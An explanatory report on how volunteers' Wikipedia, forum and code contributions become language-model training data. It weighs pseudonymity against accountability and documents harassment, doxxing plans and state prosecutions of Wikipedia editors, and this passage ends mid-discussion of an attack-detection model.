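# Contributor anonymity and accountability in the provenance of AI training data

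## How volunteers' writing becomes training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text and computer code, called training data. AI companies buy or commission some of it, but much of it comes from volunteers who wrote it for other purposes, such as editing Wikipedia, answering questions on forums, or publishing code for anyone to use. Many of these contributors use a pseudonym, a lasting name that is not their legal one.

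The process is easiest to see on Wikipedia, because it publishes both its text and a record of who changed what. Volunteers have been writing it since 2001, and by 2025 it had over 65 million articles in more than 340 languages (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*).

### From an edit to a model

Suppose an editor with the username Marshwren adds the sentence "The bridge reopened in 1954 after flood repairs" to a Wikipedia article about a small town, citing a local newspaper. When Marshwren publishes the change, the software stores a complete new version of the article, called a "revision". Any reader can find that revision in a list under the "View history" tab. Each line of the list gives the date and time of the change, the username, and an optional note from the editor about the change, according to the site's *Help:Page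 history*. Readers can also compare any two versions, so they can easily confirm that Marshwren added the sentence about the bridge.

If Marshwren had edited without logging in before November 2025, the line would have shown an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and often reveals its rough location. English Wikipedia now labels logged-out edits with a generated name such as "~2025-01234-78", as *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) reported in the volunteers' newspaper, the *Signpost*.

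About twice a month, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers, publishes bulk copies of the encyclopedia called database dumps. Wikipedia's documented export format gives every revision record a timestamp and a "contributor" field for the username and account number, so the dumps include names as well as text. But the dump that AI developers usually choose holds only the newest version of each article, and its contributor field shows whoever saved the page last. If someone else has since fixed a comma elsewhere in the article, the dump lists that person's username with Marshwren's sentence. Connecting the sentence to Marshwren requires a much larger set of files that includes every saved revision.

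The contributor's name is lost at the next stage, cleaning. NVIDIA's *Wikipedia*, part of the guide to the chipmaker's free data-preparation tool, Curator, describes the steps. A program finds the addresses of the dump files, downloads them, splits them into single articles, and strips out the formatting codes, leaving plain text. Each article becomes a record with its text, title, ID number, web address, language, and the name of its dump file, but no field for a contributor. Most people who build training sets "flatten the output into text", in the words of Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, and so lose who created the revision, when, and under what license. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial arm, offers a dataset that keeps more of this information, but its version data, too, describe only the latest revision of each article.

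Developers also collect Wikipedia through large web archives such as Common Crawl, which may be the more common route, as Clayoquot and Bayer note in *Wikipedia's political bias*. These archives save pages as a visitor would see them. A Wikipedia article has no byline, so a crawled copy never contained Marshwren's name. But editors customarily sign their comments on talk pages, where they argue over an article's wording. At least one open training set includes those pages, so some usernames may well reach a model as part of the text.

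A model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer now splits the text into tokens, which are short strings, usually words or pieces of words, from a fixed list. It replaces each token with its position on the list. "Reopened" might become two numbers, one for "re" and one for "opened". Developers train a model on sequences of a set length, often thousands of tokens, and articles rarely fit that length exactly. A packing program therefore joins the tokenized documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cuts the result into sequences of that length. The last paragraph about Marshwren's town may end up in the same sequence as a recipe and the opening of a software manual.

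Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, places the loss of authorship at tokenization and packing, while Wikimedia Enterprise places it at parsing. The two accounts are compatible, because authorship becomes harder to recover at each stage. After cleaning, the record no longer has the username but still has a title and a web address, so an engineer could, with patience, find the author in the page history. After packing, only a long sequence of numbers remains, and it can't be traced to the page unless the developer has kept a separate index, as Xue's software does.

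During training, the model predicts each token from those before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal values to make the correct token a little more likely next time. Marshwren's sentence accounts for about a dozen predictions among trillions. A model can memorize a sentence that recurs often enough in its data, but it could not memorize the username, which was not in the data.

The dataset omits Marshwren's pseudonym, but the article's history still includes it. Anyone who recognizes the bridge sentence in a chatbot's answer can search that history for the revision, see the minute Marshwren saved it, and from there find everything else Marshwren has done on the site. The record never included Marshwren's legal name.

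### The other contributors

Forum posts follow much the same path, with a username beside each post and usually no other record of the person. Programmers, by contrast, track changes to their code with version-control software, most often Git, which attaches an author name and email address to every change. Many programmers enter their real ones, so the public history of an open-source project can reveal much more about its contributors than Wikipedia's does.

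Paid annotators, by contrast, are known to the firm that pays them but generally not to the public, which has no revision history showing what they did. AI companies or their contractors hire them to write model answers, label examples and rank a model's replies. Developers use the results to shape a model's behavior after it has learned from the bulk text.

### Who does what at Wikipedia

Unpaid editors write and curate Wikipedia's articles and make most of its editorial rules, while the Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers, employs engineers and lawyers, and signs contracts. In March 2026, after what Reeves and colleagues describe as long and at times heated discussions, English Wikipedia's editors decided to bar text generated by language models.

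Wilmot (2026) writes in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that even Jimmy Wales, who helped found Wikipedia, has no special editorial powers. When he objected in November 2025 to the framing of the article "Gaza genocide", one volunteer replied that Wales was "just an editor."

Some volunteers hold extra powers. Administrators, whom other editors elect, can delete articles and block accounts. Ryan McGrady, a researcher and longtime volunteer, writes in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) that there are slightly more than 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that had 15 members in late 2025, settles serious disputes over how editors behave and can ban people from a subject or from the site, but it does not decide what articles should say. CheckUsers are vetted volunteers who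 are allowed to see the technical data behind an account, such as its IP addresses, mainly to find out whether one person is running several accounts.

Nobody in this arrangement needs an editor's legal name. Opening an account requires only a username and a password, and an email address is optional. For most editors, the Foundation therefore has no file that matches a username to a person, though it does have technical traces that might lead to that person.

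### How far AI systems rely on Wikipedia

The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish the makeup of their training data, so the best figures come from open datasets. Wikimedia Enterprise says that Wikipedia is "in nearly every open training corpus in circulation". It has an interest in the claim because it sells access to the text, but researchers outside the Wikimedia Foundation also treat Wikipedia as a staple. Wikipedia's share of the data is less clear, and some well-known statements exaggerate it. In 2023 the Foundation's product chief, Selena Deckelmann, wrote that Wikipedia was almost always the largest source in a model's training data, but Clayoquot and Bayer checked the study behind her statement and found that it ranked Wikipedia second, with 0.19% of the tokens, after a collection of patents.

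A better measurement comes from the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte training set that a group of 28 researchers released in June 2025. In the filtered version that the group used for training, Wikipedia and its sister projects supplied 57.4 of 1,838 gigabytes, about 3.1%. The researchers did not feed every source to their models equally. They first trained small test models on one source at a time, then repeated the sources that had produced good models and cut back those that had not. Wikimedia text received the highest weight, six repetitions, along with 18 other sources, and its share of the final mix rose to 8.6%. Clayoquot and Bayer set that figure beside the shares of other contributors' work:

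| Source in the Common Pile's final training mix | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Open-access scientific papers (peS2o) | 27.4% |
| Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums | 13.5% |
| Open-source code (Stack V2) | 13.0% |
| Openly licensed web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.7% |
| Wikimedia projects | 8.6% |

These numbers probably overstate Wikipedia's share of a commercial model's training data. The Common Pile includes only openly licensed and public-domain text, which excludes most of the web and so increases the share of the remaining sources. The ranking is still informative about volunteers in general. Forum posters and programmers each supply more of the mix than Wikipedia's editors do, and the three groups together supply about 35% of it.

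Wikipedia also reaches chatbot users without any training, because many chatbots now search the web while composing an answer and cite what they find. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, tracks these citations, and Ong (2025), in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, ranks Reddit first and Wikipedia second, though a marketing firm's list is only a rough guide. This channel matters here because an edit can appear in an answer long before the next model goes into training, and the citation takes the reader to a page with its history attached.

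Demand from AI companies is visible in Wikimedia's server traffic. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) report in *Mining the commons* that automated scrapers account for 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, and that the Foundation has signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, among others. They object on grounds of consent as well as money. Wikipedia's license lets anyone reuse the text, so volunteers cannot allow public uses and refuse corporate ones.

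### How few people do most of the editing

English Wikipedia has had about 40,000 regular contributors since 2010, by McGrady's account, while the number of articles has grown past seven million. Those contributors also share the work unevenly.

*Teams without teams* (2026) covers 52,437 English articles on medicine and health. Nearly two million editors made 10.4 million edits to these articles, not counting edits by bots, the automated accounts that do routine maintenance. About two-thirds of the editors made a single edit, and more than 90% made five or fewer. A small minority made most of the edits.

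Reeves and colleagues tracked the same imbalance over almost 25 years using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone contributes equally, to 1, when one person does everything. For articles, it has stayed near 0.8 since 2005, while the share of article edits made each month by the most active 1% has grown. The share of active users who join policy discussions had fallen from about 7% to 0.8% by June 2025.

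Both studies count edits, which can be anything from a new article to a corrected comma. Neither measures whose words survive in the current text, which is what dumps copy and models are trained on. An editor with 50,000 edits may have spent years reverting vandalism and written very little. So the figures are good evidence that a small group decides what stays in Wikipedia, but weaker evidence that the same group wrote most of it.

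Those decisions have begun to attract attention from people who never edit. Wilmot writes that as chatbots repeat more of Wikipedia's content, its editors are being dragged into political fights that most of them did not seek. People who want to know who the influential contributors are include the leaders of the House Oversight Committee (2025), who have asked the Foundation for identifying details of disciplined editors. They argue that organized groups can distort articles that the public and AI systems rely on, and that nobody can properly judge this influence without knowing who is behind it. Defenders of pseudonyms answer that anyone can already inspect every edit and judge it by its sources. They say that attaching legal names would expose volunteers to harassment, arrest and lawsuits, and drive away people whose knowledge the encyclopedia needs.

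## What anonymity and accountability mean

People who want editors' legal names and people who defend pseudonyms often mean different things by "anonymity" and "accountability". The imaginary editor Marshwren illustrates the difficulty, because Marshwren's legal name is secret but other editors can ask Marshwren to explain any edit.

### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

Computer scientists who design privacy systems have developed the most exact definitions. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines a person as anonymous when an observer cannot single that person out from a group, the "anonymity set", whose members might all have done the same thing. Anonymity therefore depends on what the observer knows. Marshwren may be anonymous to a reader in another country but identifiable to a neighbor.

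An observer trying to identify Marshwren might begin with the 3,000 residents of the town with the bridge. If Marshwren then mentions having taught at the local school, the set of candidates may shrink to forty. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that observers forget nothing, so the set cannot grow again.

The size of the set can mislead, though. Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest measuring anonymity by entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If 1,000 people are equally likely to have written an edit, the entropy is about 10 bits. If the observer gives one person a 50% chance and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, it falls to about 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely people. The person under suspicion is much less anonymous than that figure suggests, so Pfitzmann and Hansen want separate measures for a whole system and for each person in it.

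Two actions, such as edits, are unlinkable when an observer cannot tell whether the same person made them. If 1,000 editors are equally likely to have made each edit, the observer's estimate of the probability that one person made both should stay close to 1 in 1,000. Marshwren's edits are fully linkable because they all carry the same username, even though Marshwren's legal name remains secret.

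Pfitzmann and Hansen define a pseudonym as any identifier other than a real name. Using one does not guarantee any particular degree of anonymity. Phone numbers and bank account numbers are both pseudonyms, but a public directory may link a phone number to its holder, while normally only the bank can do this for an account number. When someone first creates a Wikipedia username, usually only they can link it to their legal name. A pseudonym that someone uses once and discards protects them as well as having no name, while one that they use for years on several sites gives observers more and more information to connect.

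In *The Meaning of Anonymity in an Information Age*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1999) argues that people want anonymity to prevent others from getting at them. In a computerized world, she writes, "namelessness by itself is no longer sufficient" for that, because enough other information will lead to a person just as well as a name. *The Logical Structure of Intentional Anonymity* illustrates the point with the assassin from the novel *The Day of the Jackal*. The police never learn his name, but they find out exactly where he is, and the essay concludes that he is no longer anonymous.

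*Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* contrasts Nissenbaum's view with that of another philosopher, Kathleen Wallace. For Wallace, people are anonymous in a given respect when others cannot connect their traits in a way that identifies them. Nissenbaum's definition is about what others can do rather than what they know. A contributor who fears harassment has more reason to care about Nissenbaum's, since a harasser can use a phone number without knowing whose it is.

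The sociologist Gary Marx (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, lists seven kinds of "identity knowledge":

- a legal name
- an address, physical or electronic
- a pseudonym that someone could trace to a person
- a pseudonym that nobody ordinarily could trace
- distinctive appearance or behavior
- social categories such as age or religion
- signs of eligibility, such as passwords, tickets and uniforms

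People can know several of these things about Marshwren without knowing the legal name. CheckUsers can see the IP address, and any patient reader can learn Marshwren's interests and writing style. The pseudonym falls between two of Marx's kinds, because the technical traces that the Wikimedia Foundation holds might or might not lead to a person.

### Accountability

Whether anonymous contributors can be held accountable depends on whether others need to reach the person or only the account. Marshwren's fellow editors cannot find Marshwren's house, but they can leave messages for the account, undo its edits and stop it from editing. Cardiff University's *On Anonymity* similarly argues that long-standing members of online communities have a reputation to protect even if nobody knows their real names. In a passage quoted in GPPi's *Rethinking Anonymity for the Information Age* (2017), Nissenbaum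 instead calls anonymity "a safe way for people to act, transact, and participate without accountability", which would make anonymous contributors unaccountable almost by definition.

The most useful definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if the forum never imposes any, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The obligation may be informal, and the consequences may be rewards.

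Wikipedia's editors can meet all of these conditions without legal names. If another editor doubts the date of the bridge's reopening, Marshwren is expected to defend it on the talk page. Other editors judge the answer, and if Marshwren keeps adding dates that no source supports, they can take away the right to edit.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue. Someone who calls an editor unaccountable may mean that the editor behaves irresponsibly, or that nobody can make the editor answer for their actions. These are separate complaints, since an editor may be careless despite constant questioning or conscientious without any.

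Accountability is easy to confuse with traceability, attributability, transparency and credit. Traceability is the ability to link an account to a real person, and Alfred Moore, in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity and Deliberation*, points out that observers can use it covertly. A government that secretly identifies Marshwren has not asked for an explanation or given Marshwren a chance to offer one. Attributability means that people can tell who did something. Wikipedia's page history makes the bridge sentence attributable to Marshwren's account, which is necessary for accountability, but someone must still question and judge the edit. Bovens similarly says that transparency gives a forum the information it needs but cannot take the forum's place. Credit is recognition for a contribution, and it imposes no duty to explain.

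Bovens developed his definition for officials and organizations that exercise public authority, so applying it to contributors also raises the question of whom they must answer to. Volunteers who join Wikipedia accept some duty to explain their edits to other editors, but it is much less clear that they owe an explanation to a congressional committee or to everyone who uses a chatbot.

Actors other than the contributor could also be held accountable. By the time a sentence reaches a model, other editors have let it stand, a program has cleaned it, and an AI company has chosen to train on it. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands". One solution is to hold the organization responsible for the overall result, so the forum does not have to work out who did what. Bovens considers individual accountability fairer for punishment, since each person answers only for their own part. But when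 a chatbot makes a false statement, the company that chose the data is easier to find than the volunteer and has more control over what the chatbot says.

### Four aims and the identity each one needs

People who ask for accountable training data may want to punish a contributor, correct the content, hear the contributor's reasons, or give the contributor credit or money. These goals require different information.

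| Aim | Link to the contributor that it needs | When it needs a legal name |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the contributor | Lasting pseudonym | For lawsuits, fines and prosecution |
| Correct the content | None, though a lasting pseudonym helps to find related errors | Never |
| Hear the contributor's reasons | Lasting pseudonym | Rarely, mainly to check claims about the contributor's life outside the site |
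| Credit or pay the contributor | Lasting pseudonym for credit, a payment address for money | When credit must count toward a career, or when tax or banking rules require a name |

Punishment does not always require a legal name. Editors can block or ban a pseudonym, and Marx notes that an address alone, such as an email address or account number, is enough to block, charge or penalize someone. Pfitzmann and Hansen describe two ways to allow for heavier penalties. The holder of a pseudonym can put down a deposit to cover claims, or a trusted "identity broker" can check the holder's legal identity and promise to reveal it only under agreed conditions.

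All of these penalties are weaker if people can easily switch pseudonyms, which Moore notes lets them misbehave without harming their reputation. A site can respond by making new accounts harder to get, or by allowing each person only one. Anonymous credentials, which are cryptographic proofs that someone has a certain property, could enforce such a limit without revealing who anyone is. Courts, however, usually need an identifiable person to fine or imprison.

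Correcting an error does not require any link to the contributor. If the bridge really reopened in 1956, anyone with the right newspaper can change the date. A developer who wants to keep the error out of the next training set needs to know which page it came from, and the author's identity would not help. A pseudonym helps if the same account has added forty false dates, because its edit history shows the other thirty-nine. Correction alone is not accountability in Bovens's sense, since nobody has to explain anything.

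To give reasons, a contributor has to keep the same name for at least as long as the discussion lasts. Moore calls this "durability". He argues that it is enough for a kind of accountability within a discussion, because other participants can ask for reasons, notice when the contributor gives none, and point out contradictions. He distinguishes it from "connectedness", which links what people say in one place to the rest of their lives. Someone who debates politics on a forum may not want colleagues or relatives to read what they write there.

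Moore does not think that durability is always enough. He argues that people who use power in a collective decision, such as by voting, owe a stronger kind of justification that requires an identifiable person. On Wikipedia, a newcomer who suggests a change on a talk page is only arguing, but a small group of regular editors who settle what an article says, and so what models learn from it, have a kind of power. Wikipedia records their arguments and edits under the same pseudonyms, so others can check whether the two are consistent. Others cannot compare them with what the editors do elsewhere, such as work for a company with a stake in the article.

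Credit can go to a pseudonym. The philosopher Søren Kierkegaard published several early works under pseudonyms and, as Moore recounts, asked anyone quoting them to cite the pseudonym instead of him. Pseudonymous credit works less well for people who need credit to get a job. The essays in the *Book of Anonymity* (2020) appeared without their authors' names, but the editors added a citation guide in fairness to contributors who "struggle to make their labor count". In a review of the book, *Getting (or Not Getting) to Know You*, Marx (2021) writes that career pressure led to an appendix naming almost all of the contributors.

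Paying someone requires a way to get the money to them, but not necessarily their name. Marx gives the example of tip hotlines, where callers receive a number they can use to claim a reward. A company that paid thousands of contributors would probably have to collect their legal names for tax purposes, so contributors who wanted to stay pseudonymous might have to turn the money down.

### Five test cases

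A Wikipedia editor who has used one pseudonym for fifteen years is easy to hold to account but hard to keep anonymous. Anyone can read the editor's whole record, and a ban would destroy the reputation built on it. The record also contains clues to the editor's identity, such as a mention of a job or a complaint about the local weather. Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that a pseudonym used for many kinds of activity can become a substitute for the person's name. The editor could start again under a new username, but only by giving up the reputation. Fellow editors would learn little they need to know from a legal name, which would mostly be useful to people outside Wikipedia, including courts, employers and harassers.

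An unregistered visitor who makes one edit and never returns leaves no other edits to link to it. Marx makes the same point about charities, which come to "know" a regular anonymous donor but not one who gives only once. When English Wikipedia still showed these visitors' IP addresses, however, a nameless visitor could be easier to reach than Marshwren. Sometimes the address belonged to a whole school or library, and blocking it punished everyone there. Editors can correct the visitor's mistake, but they are unlikely to hear why the visitor made it.

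One person with several accounts can avoid accountability even if each account has a lasting pseudonym. In a dispute over an article, three accounts that agree look like three people, and if editors ban one, the person can carry on with the other two. People can also have honest reasons for using several accounts. Pfitzmann and Hansen treat separate pseudonyms for separate roles as a way to protect privacy, and an editor might want to keep edits about a rare illness apart from edits about a hometown. The problem arises when someone passes off their accounts as different people in the same discussion. To deal with this, editors need to know that the accounts belong to one person, but they don't need to know who that person is.

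A harder case is a publicist paid by a drug company to improve the Wikipedia article on its best-selling drug. Other editors can question the account, check its sources and ban it, but they cannot take the publicist's motives into account because they do not know them. Marx argues that people who use a realistic false name in personal communication should say so, but he sees no need for this where everyone expects pseudonyms. Everyone expects them on Wikipedia, so the publicist deceives people by hiding the client, not by using a username. If the publicist disclosed the client, readers could judge the edits accordingly, and regulators and journalists could question the company, all without the publicist's legal name. But a dishonest publicist will not disclose the client, and anyone who wants to prove the connection may have to find out who the publicist is. Identification is therefore more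 useful here than in the other four cases.

A bot that fixes date formats under its own username can be pseudonymous by Pfitzmann and Hansen's definitions, which allow the holder of a pseudonym to be a computer. But it can't be accountable by Bovens's definition, because it has no duty to justify its edits and nothing to lose if editors block it. Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest that a computer's legal identity could be a type and serial number, or could include the person responsible for running it. Only that person can explain the bot's edits and answer for them, and editors need only a pseudonym, such as Marshwren, to find them.

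## Harassment and retaliation against volunteer contributors

Defenders of pseudonyms say that contributors need them to avoid retaliation for what they write. The evidence comes from a few surveys, one detailed set of interviews and a small number of well-documented cases. Nearly all of it concerns Wikipedia, although forum posters and programmers also supply large shares of training data.

### The 2015 survey

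In November 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation ran a questionnaire about harassment on its sites for two weeks in 16 languages, and 3,845 users completed it. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate existing research on in-product communication and/or survey*, 38% were confident that someone had harassed them (the most quoted figure), 15% were unsure, and 47% were confident that nobody had. The survey also found that 51% had seen others harassed.

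The respondents chose to take part, so the 38% who reported harassment can't be taken as the rate among all editors. People who had been harassed had more reason to answer, which would push the figure up. People who had already quit because of harassment probably never saw the invitation, which would push it down. Nobody knows which effect was larger. About 1,460 respondents said they had experienced harassment. An article on downes.ca compares their share with a 2014 Pew survey, in which 40% of internet users reported personal experience of online harassment.

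The Foundation's first report also contained the strange result that 61% of the people who had experienced harassment had been victims of revenge porn. In the comments under The Signpost's *Harassment survey 2015; Luis Villa to leave WMF; knowledge engine background* (2016), one reader calculated that this would mean 891 people and found it incredible. Another said that for the first two days the form had required a number for every type of harassment, and that the analysts seemed to have counted a zero as a yes. To prove that the data included zeros, this reader used the Bhatia–Davis inequality, which limits the variance of a set of numbers given their average, minimum and maximum. If every answer lay between 1 and 100, the variance could not exceed (100 − average) × (average − 1). The published figures broke that limit, so some answers must have been below 1.

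A breakdown that the Foundation presented later in 2016 put revenge porn at 2%. The Signpost's *Foundation presents results of harassment research, plans for automated identification* (2016) lists the most common types as vandalism of content (27%), trolling or flaming (24%) and name-calling (17%). Stalking was at 13%, and threats of violence and "outing", Wikipedians' usual word for doxxing, were at 6% each. Most of what people reported was therefore hostility on the site itself, which reaches Marshwren's account whether or not anyone knows Marshwren's name. A pseudonym matters most for the rarer harms, where the attacker has to find the person.

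### Newer surveys

The Wikimedia Foundation now uses a much shorter survey and chooses whom to ask. It asks editors, "In the last 30 days, have you felt unsafe or uncomfortable contributing" to the site they are using. Anyone who answers yes sees a second question with a list of reasons. The Foundation's *Community Safety* gives examples of what feeling unsafe might mean, including fear of doxxing or retaliation by a state.

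After a first round in 2024, the Community Safety survey ran again for a week in January 2026 on the English, Spanish, Persian, French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *First test, then launch the 2026 Community Safety survey*, the software showed the question to a sample of logged-in editors with at least five edits, ranging from 3% of them on English Wikipedia to 20% on the Persian and Portuguese ones. This removes much of the self-selection because people don't have to seek out a survey about harassment. They can still ignore the question, and people who have quit never see it.

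The answers will not be comparable with those from 2015, because they concern only thirty days rather than an editing career, and because "uncomfortable" covers much more than harassment. The project's public task page, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Safety survey 2026*, lists analysis and reporting among the steps but gives no percentages. The Foundation also sent out its longer survey of active editors on April 16, 2026, but *Community Insights 2026* has no findings yet. Publications on the subject, such as *Abuse of knowledge* from the University of Technology Sydney, continue to cite the 38% figure.

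### What contributors fear

Counts of incidents show little about how people respond to a threat. The best source on that is *Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration* by Forte, Andalibi and Greenstadt (2017). In 2015 they interviewed 11 Wikipedia editors who had thought about their privacy and 12 contributors to online projects who used Tor, a network that hides its users' locations from websites and eavesdroppers. Some interviewees worried that readers might identify them, so the paper does not use lasting pseudonyms that would link each person's remarks.

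| Threat that interviewees described | Wikipedia editors (of 11) | Tor users (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or loss of privacy | 3 | 9 |
| Loss of a job or other opportunity | 4 | 6 |
| Danger to themselves or people they love | 5 | 4 |
| Harassment or intimidation | 8 | 1 |
| Damage to reputation | 4 | 2 |

Nine Tor users but only three Wikipedians named governments as a source of threats. Only two of the 23 participants mentioned legal penalties. Wikipedians in senior roles mostly feared other editors, who were behind nearly all the harassment they described, often after a quarrel over an article or a block. Some also described organized groups that regard doxxing administrators as a public service.

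These editors faced more danger as they took on more responsibility. They had given little thought to privacy when they started, and by the time they became administrators or arbitrators it was often too late to hide their identities. One remembered receiving rape and death threats at about age 13 for administrative work. A man in Europe dismissed a threat of a drive-by shooting at his home when he lived alone, but gave up some of his work on Wikipedia once his wife lived there too. An administrator said a colleague dreaded looking for a job because anyone who searched for his name would find claims that he was a monster.

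Some people protected themselves by giving up their pseudonyms. After being harassed, one woman put her real name on her user page, reasoning that nobody would hunt for something she was not hiding. Others who were open about their names held back from some work. One man who had posted his private phone number avoided blocking vandals. An editor with expertise in reproductive health, who hoped to go to medical school, stayed away from the subject of abortion.

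Forte and colleagues recruited people who already cared about privacy, so these interviews cannot show how common such experiences are. The study also missed some of the people at greatest risk. Wikipedia editors passed the invitation on to people in Iran and China, but nobody living in either country volunteered.

### Governments

Bassel Khartabil, an open-source developer and Wikipedia editor, founded the Syrian branch of Creative Commons, the organization behind the licenses that Wikipedia uses. Syrian authorities detained him in March 2012, and he disappeared from prison in October 2015. His wife announced in 2017 that the government had executed him. Khartabil was a well-known activist who worked under his own name. The reasons for his detention are undocumented, so it is unclear how much his online work contributed to it.

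In 2022, Belarusian courts sentenced two people in cases connected to their Wikipedia edits. In March, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, a pro-government Telegram channel published the personal details of a prolific editor of Russian Wikipedia who had worked on its article about the invasion, and accused him of spreading anti-Russian falsehoods. Police in Minsk arrested him, and a court jailed him for 15 days. In June, another court sentenced him to three years of restricted freedom, a form of home confinement. In April, a court sentenced a second Belarusian to two years in prison for "discrediting" the country, in a case based partly on his Wikipedia edits about political repression.

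The longest prison sentences came from Saudi Arabia, whose authorities arrested two volunteer administrators of Arabic Wikipedia in September 2020. Two human rights groups, DAWN and SMEX, made the cases public in January 2023 and said that courts had sentenced one man to 32 years and the other to eight. They also said that the Saudi government had infiltrated Wikipedia's volunteer leadership in the region, which the Wikimedia Foundation disputed. If the infiltration claim were true, pseudonyms would have protected Saudi editors less than they seemed to, since some volunteers can see the technical data behind an account.

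Democracies have put pressure on editors too. One of Forte and colleagues' interviewees pointed to a 2013 incident in which French intelligence officers pressed an editor to delete an article about a military radio station at Pierre-sur-Haute. The editor, who had not written the article, was the president of Wikimédia France, an association that supports Wikipedia. The association said the officers had apparently picked him because he was easy to identify. He deleted the article, but other editors restored, expanded and translated it, and for a while it was the most viewed page on French Wikipedia.

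### A news magazine

In February 2025 a journalist at the French weekly *Le Point* wrote to a pseudonymous editor who had worked on the Wikipedia article about the magazine. He said he would publish a piece giving the editor's identity and job, and would ask the editor's employer for a reaction. Hundreds of French Wikipedians signed an open letter against what they called intimidation of volunteers. *Le Point* replied with a petition against "disinformation and denigration" on Wikipedia.

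The magazine had reason to complain, since an encyclopedia article can do lasting harm to a publication. But the journalist did not need the editor's name to dispute the article, and a call to the editor's employer could get the editor fired without correcting the article. The dispute also counts against the idea that harassment comes from anonymous people, since the journalist signed his message.

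### The Heritage Foundation's plan

In January 2025, The Forward reported that the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank that produced the Project 2025 policy plan, planned to "identify and target" Wikipedia editors. Heritage described the plan in a slideshow it sent to Jewish foundations and other prospective donors to Project Esther, its program against antisemitism and anti-Zionism. Its stated reason was that some editors were "abusing their position" by publishing content that Heritage considers antisemitic.

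Heritage did not make clear which content it meant. The Forward reported that some Jewish groups had recently complained about articles on Israel and the war in Gaza, and about editors' June 2024 decision to treat the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organization, as a generally unreliable source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

The slides were much more specific about how to find people. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Prepares for 'Increase in Threats' to US Editors* lists several methods from the document, which has the title "Wikipedia Editor Targeting":

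- comparing patterns in editors' writing
- searching hacked databases for usernames that editors had reused elsewhere
- running photographs through PimEyes, a face-search service
- estimating editors' locations
- creating fake accounts to "reveal patterns and provoke reactions"

The leaders of the Heritage Foundation's project were to include a former FBI agent. Its staff would use fake accounts to try to trick Wikipedia editors into sharing personal details or clicking on tracking links. These methods do not require the Wikimedia Foundation's cooperation, so its refusal to hand over data would not stop them.

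*The Heritage Foundation's Ghost War on Wikipedia*, published by Beutler Ink, a consulting firm whose business includes Wikipedia, points out that the slides do not explain what would happen to editors after they were identified. A Heritage spokesperson told The Forward that she could not answer questions about the project, including how Heritage would target editors. An administrator interviewed for the article found the plan frightening but the techniques familiar. She said earlier doxxing had mostly grown out of personal conflicts or improvised online campaigns, so a well-funded institution would be a new kind of opponent.

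The Forward could not establish whether the work had begun. The visible consequences were on Wikipedia's side, where editors had blacklisted Heritage's website by late March 2025, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Blacklist Heritage Foundation* (2025). The blacklist is a sensible precaution because Heritage had proposed using links to track people, but it also makes Heritage's publications harder to cite. The larger risk may be imitation. Moody, in *Heritage Foundation Presentation Details Plans To Doxx And Target Wikipeda Editors*, worries that other groups will copy the method if doxxing makes some editors stop writing. The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* described 2025 as a year in which people openly targeted volunteer editors for doxxing.

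### Did the pseudonyms help?

| Case | Did the target use a pseudonym? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2012 | No, he was publicly known | Irrelevant |
| French intelligence, 2013 | No, he was publicly known | Protected the article's authors, whom the officers did not summon |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Belarus, March 2022 | Yes | Failed |
| Belarus, April 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
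| *Le Point*, 2025 | Yes | Failed |
| Heritage Foundation, 2025 | Yes, for most possible targets | Unknown |

On this count, pseudonyms failed twice, clearly helped once and made no difference once. This does not show that they rarely work, because an editor whom the police look for and cannot find usually goes unreported. A rare exception came in 2015, when Jimmy Wales announced that he could not name that year's Wikipedian of the Year because doing so would endanger the winner.

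In the French case, the officers wanted the article removed and went to the one person they could easily reach, not to the people who had written it. This suggests that a pseudonym, at best, makes a contributor harder to find. That may be enough to deter a bored vandal or a hurried official, but not a security service or a journalist with time to spare.

### Harassers have pseudonyms too

Anonymity protects the people who send threats as well as the contributors who receive them. For *Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration*, McDonald, Hill and colleagues interviewed 11 people involved in privacy and security decisions at five collaborative projects. They start from the premise that anonymity makes it easier both to seek support and to spread hate speech. Someone who receives a death threat from an account with no legal name attached has little information to give the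 police.

Real names might deter some harassment, but the best measurement suggests the effect would be limited. In 2016 Ellery Wulczyn, a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, worked with Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, on software to detect personal attacks. Ten people judged each comment in a sample, and the researchers trained a model on their ratings. The early version had obvious gaps. According to The Signpost, it gave "Your intellect is lacking" only a 10% chance of being an attack.

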